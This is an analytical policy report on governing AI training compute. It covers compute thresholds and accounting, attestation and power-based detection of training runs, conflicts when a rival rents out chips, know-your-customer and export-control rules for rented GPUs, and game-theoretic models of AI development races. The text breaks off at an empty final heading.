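Compute accounting estimates how many operations a customer's machines have performed. The simplest method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the time the customer had them, and an assumed rate of use. A provider can do this from its billing records. With access to the machines, it can get a better estimate from counters on the chips or from the flow of data to and from their memory.

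The best-known threshold is 10²⁶ operations. From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above it, and California's AI law, SB 53, uses the same number. At Colossus 1, Anthropic has about 220,000 GPUs. Suppose each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and Anthropic gets 40% of that in practice:

220,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

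10²⁶ ÷ (8.8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.14 million seconds, or about 13 days

In 2024, Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of this size needed around 60,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days, though at the 34% utilization they assumed, about 57 days would be enough. Either way, the run would occupy a large cluster for weeks, and a provider would almost certainly notice it.

But the total is only an upper limit on the size of any single job, and for a tenant as large as Anthropic that limit is little help in telling what the tenant is doing. If Anthropic kept Colossus 1 this busy, it would use about 28 × 10²⁶ operations a year, whether it was training one frontier model, running hundreds of small experiments or serving customers. Serving customers could pass 10²⁶ by itself, since a model with 500 billion active parameters uses that many operations to process 100 trillion tokens.

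Compute accounting is more useful for ruling customers out. A customer with 1,000 of these GPUs would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the provider could safely ignore it. For a large customer, the provider also needs classification to work out how much of the total went into a single training run.

### Most Claude models fall below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. The post calls this really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring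 compute.

Anthropic seems to have expected its models to grow faster than they have. The company told a writer, whom Willison (2025) quoted in March 2025, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10²⁶ but that future models would be much bigger. McCandlish now credits many of the recent gains to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs don't get much larger.

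OpenAI also seems to be progressing faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's base models have improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI may also have used more compute, so the speedup may not be due to algorithms alone.

A law that relies only on 10²⁶ therefore misses most of one leading developer's new models. McCandlish said the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules. However, Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10²⁶. If they did, the threshold would still cover the models that most worried the US government in June.

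Since June, Anthropic has proposed that regulators lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than most developers and thinks the change would therefore affect it more, so the proposal isn't an obvious attempt to burden competitors. All of Colossus 1 could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 32 hours. At the $5.30 per GPU-hour that Anthropic's June lease implies, renting that much compute would cost about $37 million, compared with $370 million for 10²⁶.

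Many more companies can afford $37 million, which weakens one of the main arguments for the scheme. Heim and colleagues argue that the burden would be light because only a handful of developers would ever exceed the threshold. Lowering the threshold also helps only for a limited time. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a fifth each year, a threshold ten times lower would make up for about 17 months of progress.

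Smaller training runs also weaken the 2024 paper's argument that it would be impractical for a developer to avoid a threshold by splitting a run among several providers, so that none of them sees enough compute to report. Heim and colleagues expected each new generation of models to need about ten times as much compute as the last, and a developer would have to find more than ten large providers. If a capable new model falls below the threshold anyway, the developer doesn't need to split the run. Even without trying to hide anything, Anthropic might use different suppliers for different stages of training, and none of them would know the total compute.

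*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that training runs split across providers are hard to detect unless the providers share information. A provider that shares such information with its competitors risks breaking antitrust law, as Heim and colleagues recognise.

Heim and colleagues expected better algorithms to make the 10²⁶ threshold obsolete and wanted regulators to keep revising it. They also suggested looking at other signs of risk, such as the training data. McCandlish says regulators should consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but says loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

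Measures such as a model's loss or abilities may track danger better than compute does, but a provider can't determine them from power use or bills, because somebody has to run the model on chosen text or tasks. If regulators switch from measuring compute to measuring capabilities, compute providers will be able to verify much less on their own.

### What providers can't see without the code and data

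Classification and accounting don't show what data a model was trained on, how the developer built it or whether anyone tested it for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues call checking these things "detailed workload verification". A provider could do it by reading the customer's code and data, but Heim and colleagues reject this method, and providers' contracts generally forbid it.

Confidential computing might allow some of these checks without giving away secrets. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip whose contents even the owner of the machine can't read. The chip can also sign a statement about which software it ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how this could prove that a model took a safety test:

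1. The protected environment loads the model, the test software and the test questions.
2. It computes a short digital fingerprint of each, which would change if anybody altered the original.
3. It runs the test and publishes the overall result.
4. It signs a statement that ties the result to those fingerprints.

The developer doesn't have to show anyone the model, and the testers don't have to show the developer their questions. If the developer knew the questions, it could train the model to behave well on just those. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests running such tests at regular intervals during training, so that a regulator could follow how the model's abilities develop.

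In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. By April 2026 Microsoft was selling a service that runs a language model inside a protected environment, and Anthropic had published its own design. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) concludes that running models this way is becoming feasible. Proving facts about a training run on thousands of chips is harder. Even for a single test, the method in *Attestable Audits* has to compress larger models first, so the proof covers a slightly different model from the one customers use.

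Confidential computing can also interfere with other checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes devices that record samples of the data moving between accelerators, but notes that the data may be unreadable if the customer uses confidential computing. For the check to work, the customer would then have to disclose some of its encryption keys or turn the protection off. A provider that sells strong privacy is therefore less able to inspect, and depends more on customers agreeing to provide proof.

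### When the provider competes with the customer

Heim and colleagues worried mainly about providers that are too close to their customers. If a provider and a developer are partners, both profit from rapid progress, and they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". This describes Amazon's position with Anthropic quite well. SpaceX, which has no reported stake in Anthropic, might also report Anthropic in order to hold back a competitor.

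SpaceX's finances make it less likely, for now, to report a violation by Anthropic. At the full rate, Anthropic's rent will be more than three times the recent revenue of the rest of SpaceX's AI business. A report that delayed the next Claude by a month would probably help Grok very little, and it could lose SpaceX its largest tenant. SpaceX would have more reason to report a violation if it wanted the machines back, because it would then have little rent to protect and the report could hurt a departing competitor.

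Google has more reason than SpaceX to exaggerate because it depends much less on Anthropic's rent, but its shares in Anthropic give it a reason not to. Amazon's reported warning about Fable 5 suggests that providers don't act only on financial incentives.

A biased compute provider could help or harm a customer without lying. Rahman and Tajdari note that the user of their classifier can choose the level of certainty required to flag a job. A regulator would probably want to catch every training run and accept more false alarms, while a provider would rather not bother honest customers. A provider could therefore choose a low threshold to harm a customer, or a high one to keep a customer, and easily defend either choice. A regulator could prevent this by setting the threshold itself.

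Better monitoring would also give the compute provider more information about its competitor. FTC staff found that providers already received valuable information from their partners, and a duty to verify would give every provider a reason to ask for more. Customers would have to declare their plans before a large training run, which would tell a competitor when to expect a new model. Physical measurements can also reveal a model's design and even its trained parameters, as earlier research cited by Gargiulo and Kulp showed.

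Even a simple count of operations is sensitive. AI companies usually keep the compute used for each model secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures would hurt the company competitively. A provider that could match a training run to a finished model would know how much compute the developer had needed to reach that level of performance, and so how good its methods were. Anthropic has now revealed a rough limit on the compute used for most of its models, but SpaceX could learn much more exact figures.

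No competitor would check the training that a provider does on its own computers. SpaceX is training Grok 5 on its own machines, so no outside provider can count the operations. The same problem is larger at Google and Meta. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the two companies own about a third of the world's AI compute and that their frontier labs may use roughly half of that share, or about 15% of the world total. Rules that applied only to rented computers would not cover this compute at these two companies alone, and would give every developer another reason to own its machines.

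### Leasing a whole cluster

When one customer rents an entire cluster, the compute provider may see little of what happens on it. If the customer rents the machines without any of the provider's software (known as "bare metal"), the customer controls everything that runs on them. The provider still runs the network, but it can't rely on readings from the chips, because they pass through the customer's software. Billing records add little, since they show the same number of GPUs every month. SpaceX may keep more control than this at Colossus 1, but the published terms don't specify how much it can see.

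A compute provider can at least measure a data centre's electricity use, which can help show whether a large training run is under way. In such a run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Users' requests arrive at irregular times and don't produce this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software designed to find the rhythm even when it drifts. The software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter only has to take two readings a second, so the equipment could be fairly ordinary.

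The electricity data came from a computer simulation, though, in which the main job accounted for 90% of the computing power. A tenant that mostly serves users and trains on a small part of the site could be much harder to catch. The method also finds any job with a similar rhythm, even if it isn't training. But training with the only disguise that worked well took roughly two to four times as much compute to produce an equally good model in small experiments. The software still caught at least 87% of the runs that used this disguise over a full day of observation.

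### Possible remedies

Compute providers could start by separating the staff who monitor customers from those who develop AI models. This is cheap and would make it harder for Grok's engineers to learn about Claude. But outsiders would struggle to verify the separation, and the same executives would still run both groups. Musk reportedly judges SpaceX's chips by how much money they earn, so he needs some customer usage figures to run the business. Separating the staff also wouldn't change SpaceX's reasons to report too much or too little.

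Landlords could send their reports only to a regulator. This would keep one tenant's plans from reaching the others and reduce the antitrust risk, but the landlord would still see whatever it had collected. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That protects privacy when the provider is neutral, but a landlord would be judging whether its own competitor's activity looks suspicious. Automatic reports under fixed rules would give the landlord less discretion but would send the government more data about innocent customers.

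A tenant should also normally be able to see a report about itself and answer it. After the government's secret letter in June, Anthropic has good reason to worry about accusations it can't read. Exceptions could apply when a warning would let somebody destroy evidence.

A neutral auditor would deal with more of these problems. It could install its own power meter on the cable entering a data centre, so that neither the landlord nor the tenant controlled the readings. It could also work with all of a developer's suppliers and add up their figures, which no single landlord can do. The equipment for more detailed checks is less advanced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster so that parties that don't trust each other could check it later, but the paper only outlines the design.

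Auditors inside the developer could examine training data and safety tests, which meters don't show. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Meters would still help auditors check that the developer had told them about all its large training runs.

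This combination looks much better than relying on a competitor, but it has drawbacks. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that probes on individual chips would need constant on-site supervision. An auditor that served every frontier developer would hold so many of their secrets that spies would target it. Somebody also has to pay the auditor, ideally not the companies it inspects, since they could switch to a more lenient one.

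Compute providers should have the same duties when they use their own machines as when they rent them out, as Heim and colleagues propose. But equal rules wouldn't bring equal scrutiny if every provider inspected its own site, because SpaceX would inspect Anthropic but no one else would inspect SpaceX. SpaceX could also mislead a regulator more easily than Anthropic could mislead SpaceX, because SpaceX controls the hardware as well as the software. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for providers. They note that financial regulators face a similar problem with companies that run their own banks.

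## Know-your-customer rules for rented computing power

Before a compute provider can check a developer's work on a regulator's behalf, it has to know who the developer is. This is easy with Anthropic or Google, and much harder with a company registered in Singapore last month. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a provider to verify its customers' identities, keep the evidence and look out for signs that a customer isn't what it claimed to be. Some versions also require the provider to ask how the customer plans to use the machines.

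### What banks have to do

US banks have had to keep records and report large cash transactions since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress also made them identify their customers. To open an account for a person, a bank now collects a name, address, date of birth and identification number, and takes reasonable steps to verify them.

A company's name is much weaker proof of identity than a person's, because almost anyone can register a company. A 2016 rule therefore requires banks to ask business customers who their beneficial owners are, meaning the people who own at least a quarter of the company or who control it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a Treasury Department proposal from November to change parts of this rule, including how often banks must collect the information.

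When a customer resells rented compute, the owner of the machines knows the reseller but not the people using them. Large American banks have the same problem with small foreign banks. A small foreign bank that wants to move dollars usually holds an account at a large American bank, which knows the foreign bank but not the people whose payments pass through the account. US law requires the American bank to look into the foreign bank's business.

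Know-your-customer checks stop only some of the criminals who use banks. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seized less than 1% of the criminal money moving through the financial system. Large amounts of compute should be easier to trace than money, because a big training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, while money can pass through ten accounts in an afternoon.

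### The American attempt, 2021 to 2025

President Trump signed the first US order on the identity of cloud customers on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It required the Commerce Department to write rules that would make US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order was a response to foreign hackers who were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could identify them.

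President Biden's October 2023 order on AI gave the checks another purpose. Cloud companies would have to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department chose a better test, the requirement would apply to training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations on a very large cluster.

Commerce combined the two in a proposed rule in January 2024. The rule would have required US cloud companies to collect their foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and to identify the beneficial owners of corporate customers. A company with a good programme against abuse could have applied for an exemption from these identity checks. A company that learned a foreign customer was training a model above the threshold would have had 15 days to report the customer and the run.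 Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to check their own customers in the same way.

An obvious weakness of the proposal was that foreign customers could avoid it by renting from a non-American provider. It would also have affected American customers slightly, because a cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. This removed the main basis for the reports on training runs, but not for the identity checks, which rest on Trump's own 2021 order. Commerce doesn't appear to have finalized either requirement since. Cloud companies still check customers' names against the US sanctions lists, because serving anyone on them is illegal, but a customer with an invented name will pass that check.

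### Renting chips that a company can't buy

Meanwhile, Chinese developers were renting chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. Since 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a US licence to get the most advanced Nvidia chips, even for a data centre in another country. But the Commerce Department's old opinions on remote access to software also put cloud computing power outside export controls, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data centre could therefore buy the chips and rent them to the Chinese company.

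Compute rental became a large business. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate the market for rented compute in Southeast Asia.

The US government moved to restrict remote access to advanced chips in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen this happen before, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. (The government now says "super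 intelligence" where most people say AI.)

| | Proposal of January 2024 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to check | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Chip exporters, and owners and operators of data centres abroad |
| Whom they look for | Any foreign customer | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo |
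| Threshold | None for identity; 10²⁶ operations for reports on training | 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" |
| What follows | Records and reports | A licence, or no supply |
| In force | No | Yes |

### Who must check what under the November rule

A company that ships advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if it knows the data centre will give a Chinese company a "significant" amount of computing power. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a seller can't protect itself by deliberately not asking. Nvidia or a server maker therefore has to ask a data centre about its tenants as well as the data centre itself.

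Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a change of use after the sale, even by somebody who had no part in the sale. A data centre that bought its chips two years ago for European customers needs a licence before it rents a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese customer, even though the chips stay where they are. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep serving them. The bureau decides applications case by case.

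TPP, or total processing performance, measures a chip's speed. It multiplies the trillions of operations the chip can do per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This threshold is much lower than the one in the 2024 proposal. If each of the 760 chips sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek said it trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips of about the same speed, which is 2.7 times the new threshold. Garcia Herrero writes that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre.

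A customer could try to stay under the threshold by renting 500 chips at each of several sites. The rule counts sites together if their operator links them to share work as one system. Unlinked sites are poorly suited to training a large model but work well for answering users' requests, so the rule probably restricts Chinese developers' training more than their inference.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the bureau thinks these countries carry a higher risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if regular reports on the shipments are filed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can therefore keep building in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, but they still need a licence to supply a significant amount of compute to a Chinese customer there.

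Another exemption covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or a social network shows its users. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs recommender systems and also develops language models, and the same GPUs can be used for both. A data centre operator that relies on the exemption has to know who its customer is and what the customer is running, and usage data show the latter only imperfectly.

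The bureau expects sellers and data centres to look into any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. But whether they need a licence depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and that can change. Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. A data centre that finds that a Singaporean customer has Chinese founders may need legal advice on whether a licence is required.

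The rule also seems to leave out data centres in the United States. It applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, and renting a chip in Ohio to a Chinese company over the internet involves none of these. Wiley Rein says the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud services but doesn't end it. The 2024 proposal would have covered the Chinese company in this example. Providers therefore have no general duty to identify foreigners who rent chips in the United States, although the rule for chips abroad is strict.

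### What has happened to Moonshot and others

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release about every six months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that people familiar with the company's plans expect this gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. If Moonshot's schedule depended only on compute, a doubling of the gap would mean that about half its compute was abroad. This estimate is crude because research and data also take time, but it suggests that Moonshot relies heavily on overseas chips.

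The forecast doesn't yet show that the rule has slowed anyone down. It describes the worst case, comes from anonymous sources, and appeared a week after the rule took effect, when existing suppliers still had almost three months to get a licence.

The same report says that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has delayed its GLM-5.5 model, which it had planned to release in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American developers' growing success in preventing distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. The rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with a new design. The company says it performs as well as models three or four times its size. A shortage of chips can also encourage a developer to find methods that need fewer of them.

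The rule affected companies that rent out chips sooner. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300, one of the newest chips, fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index cited by The Business Times. The rule was only a week old by then, so other causes may have contributed. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that the head of the company behind the index said Asian data centres were "trying to broker it into the US". If they succeed, American developers will rent some of the chips that their Chinese competitors lose.

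Host countries have reasons both to ignore evasion and to enforce the rule. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and that some of the projects depend on Chinese demand. But the bureau has said that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips.

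Malaysia has so far cooperated. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that the country has advised data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies, including Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. A list of names is easy for a data centre to follow, but it doesn't help with companies not yet listed.

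### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 but which doesn't appear to have become law, would let Commerce control remote access to a chip directly. The November rule has made the bill less urgent, but the bill would still give the policy a firmer legal basis. At present Commerce has to treat a new tenant as a new use of an exported chip. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies are contestable. The bill could also cover chips inside the United States.

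Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location. This would help against smuggling but much less against rental, because a rented chip stays where its owner said it would be.

Lawmakers were trying to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill in November, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026). Measures that would struggle to pass alone have a better chance there, because Congress passes a defence bill every year.

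### Does renting to a rival weaken these checks?

SpaceX already knows who Anthropic and Google are, though AI developers that rent out computing power might be expected to do weaker know-your-customer (KYC) checks, since they have other business and want the income. Because both customers are American companies, neither the 2024 proposal nor the November rule would require SpaceX to report anything about their own training runs, however large. Both measures are meant to identify foreign customers who hide who they are, so they would reveal little about leases between well-known American rivals.

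Problems arise when someone other than the well-known tenant uses the machines. A tenant could sublet just 0.35% of the GPUs at Colossus 1 and pass the 760-chip threshold that the US government considers significant abroad. There is no sign that Anthropic has sublet any, and it would be strange if it had while it was rationing its own customers. But if Anthropic's growth slowed, the minimum payments it owes its cloud suppliers would give it a strong reason to sublet spare capacity. Landlords can forbid subletting without their consent, and a landlord that competes with the tenant might want to refuse.

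Some startups with more servers than they need have already reached that point. They start renting out servers almost by accident. They may have no staff who have ever checked who owns a customer, and they lose money every day the servers sit idle.

SpaceX is also new to the cloud business, but it is a less worrying provider. Export law has long restricted who may work on American rockets, so the company must already employ people who know export controls well, and they have only a few customers to check. Amazon has far more compliance staff but also far more customers to check.

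### From CoreWeave to Google to OpenAI

In June 2025 Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that CoreWeave would supply Nvidia chips to Google's cloud business, which would resell the capacity to OpenAI. The companies don't seem to have confirmed CoreWeave's part publicly. CoreWeave owns chips but rents many of its buildings, so the chain of suppliers can start with a property company.

| Company | Knows | May not know |
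|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | CoreWeave | That Google or OpenAI is involved |
| CoreWeave | Google, and OpenAI if Google says so | What OpenAI runs, and for whom |
| Google | OpenAI | OpenAI's customers |
| OpenAI | The account holders who use its models | The people who use an account holder's product |
| A business that builds on OpenAI's models | Its own users, if it asks them to register | Whether they have registered under their real names |

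No company on this list knows all the others. This hardly matters here, because OpenAI is one of the best-known AI developers and CoreWeave already had its own contract with OpenAI.

Suppose an unknown foreign developer took OpenAI's place. Under the 2024 proposal, Google would have had to identify the developer, but CoreWeave would have had to identify only Google. If the developer did something dangerous, CoreWeave could shut off the machines but would have to ask Google which ones the developer was using. Two large American companies could resolve this in a phone call, but it would take much longer if the intermediary were a small foreign firm that didn't want to answer.

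A chain of companies in Malaysia comes closer to what US officials worry about. According to The Business Times, The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by YTL, a Malaysian group. In such an arrangement, YTL's direct customer could be a little-known company, while the user is one of China's largest technology firms. Alibaba also runs a cloud business, so its own customers could be using the chips too.

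The November rule deals with this better than the old controls did because it covers "indirect" access. An operator in YTL's position now has to look beyond the name on the contract and ask whom its customer is working for. But the operator still depends on the answer it gets. It can ask for ownership records and contracts, and it may notice who pays the bills or which country the data traffic goes to, though a careful intermediary can make most of that look innocent.

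### The tenant's own customers

A company that can't rent chips can still use the models that run on them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. Some of the exchanges went through services that resell access to Claude, so this case involved resale chains too.

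Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies more than half owned by companies from China or other countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The rule resembles a bank's check on beneficial owners, but Anthropic has to apply it to a huge number of accounts, many of them small. SpaceX and Amazon, which rent computing power to Anthropic, couldn't do this for it. They see that their chips are in use, but can't tell a fraudulent account's requests from anyone else's.

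Competition between landlord and tenant does get in the way of checking the tenant's customers. The landlord could check them only if the tenant handed over their names, and Anthropic would be foolish to give its list of business customers to Google, which wants to sell Gemini to the same companies. Banks rarely have this problem, because most of their customers don't compete with them. The same problem arises when one cloud company resells another's computing power. Google is reluctant to tell CoreWeave who its customers are, since CoreWeave could offer them a lower price.

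### Are large contracts easier to watch?

A government might still prefer a few enormous leases to thousands of small ones. SpaceX and Anthropic have told investors how much Anthropic pays each month, when either side can end the arrangement and, at least for the June lease, roughly how many GPUs it covers. Nobody publishes similar details about ordinary cloud customers. Officials who wanted to know where American frontier models run could learn a good deal from a dozen securities filings and ask a handful of companies about the rest. A provider with only a few large customers can also examine each one properly.

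This is a good argument, but only about the tenants' own use. Companies publish these figures for investors, so the figures show who pays and how much, but not who uses the machines. Even the payers' names can be missing, as they are in SpaceX's and Alphabet's accounts.

Small deals don't appear in disclosures to investors. At the $5.30 per GPU-hour that Anthropic's June lease implies, renting 760 H100s would cost about $3 million a month, and no company of SpaceX's size would mention a customer that small to its shareholders. Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, so the deals that investors can see are about 400 times as large as the ones the November rule is meant to catch.

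Banks deal with part of this problem through the travel rule. A US bank that sends a transfer of $3,000 or more must pass the sender's name and address to the next bank in the chain. Compute resellers could do something similar for any customer who rents more than a set number of chips. They could send the customer's name to a regulator instead of the next company in the chain, which might be a competitor. The regulator could then piece together the whole chain.

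Such a duty would fail at the first reseller that lied or refused to answer. The rules would therefore also have to require the landlord to stop supplying any reseller that didn't report, much as the 2024 proposal would have required of American cloud companies with foreign resellers.

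## How rental changes the race between developers

Even if every compute provider knew exactly who was using its chips, renting them to a rival could make AI development faster or less careful. Economists and AI researchers have built several models of races between developers, but in most of them no competitor sells equipment to another.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

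A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of a rival's success. The second team stays back as long as losing is worth at least as much as winning:

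s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead (Δ) of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the chance rises to 80%.

In this model, renting compute to the leader makes the outcome safer, and renting to the runner-up makes the outcome more dangerous. Axios describes OpenAI as Anthropic's biggest competitor, so the effect of SpaceX's lease to Anthropic depends mostly on which of the two was ahead. If OpenAI was ahead, the lease narrowed the gap and gave both companies more reason to hurry.

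The risk of disaster also falls when fewer teams compete. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and e = 1, the average chance of disaster is 75% with three teams and 67% with two. So the risk would fall if SpaceX eventually gave up on frontier models and earned its money from renting out compute instead.

A more surprising result is that two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, face a 50% chance of disaster instead of 67%. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. If a developer rents chips to a rival, what it learns from the rival's chip use could therefore do harm.

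*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time, and danger arises when the leading firm gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises steadily. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, each does better by slowing down as long as the other does too. This restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

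This second model seems closer to real AI development, where companies make many decisions over years and watch each other closely. A landlord that notices a large training run on its machines can react months before the resulting AI model comes out. But only SpaceX gets this kind of warning from the rental, because it can watch Anthropic's chips at Colossus 1 and Anthropic can't watch Grok's.

### When cheaper compute buys safety

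Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked whether developers become more careful when compute gets cheaper. Each developer in their model divides its compute between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs):

performance: p = B × Xp^β

safety: s = A × Xs^α ÷ p^θ

A and B measure how productive a developer is, and α and β measure how quickly its results improve with extra compute. θ, the most important number, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as the system improves. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance, and its chance of avoiding a disaster is s/(1 + s).

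If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Jensen and colleagues found that for two identical developers, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β, and more likely if θ is above it. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. With these values, if a developer with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster doubles both kinds of compute, its chance rises to 83% at θ = 0.5 and falls to 74% at θ = 2.

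Nobody appears to have measured θ for frontier models, so the condition can't be used to tell whether extra compute has made anyone safer. Jensen and colleagues also tested their results at many settings of their model instead of proving them.

The paper's results for a discount to a single developer are more relevant to rental. It gives Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example of such a discount. If one developer gets compute cheaply enough, its rivals can't keep up, and it can win while spending heavily on safety. But a moderate discount can reduce safety. Even a discount for a developer that is somewhat more worried about safety than its rival often makes a disaster more likely. Trusting Anthropic more than its competitors may therefore not be a good enough reason to welcome the Colossus 1 lease.

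*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar findings from an experiment in which pairs of human participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. It attributes unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, as well as to a taste for risk. If companies behave the same way, a lease that eases Anthropic's fear of falling behind could increase OpenAI's.

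Anthropic pays SpaceX a high price, but the lease had much the same effect as a large price cut, because in May Anthropic could hardly have found so many working chips elsewhere at any price.

### Where the models break down

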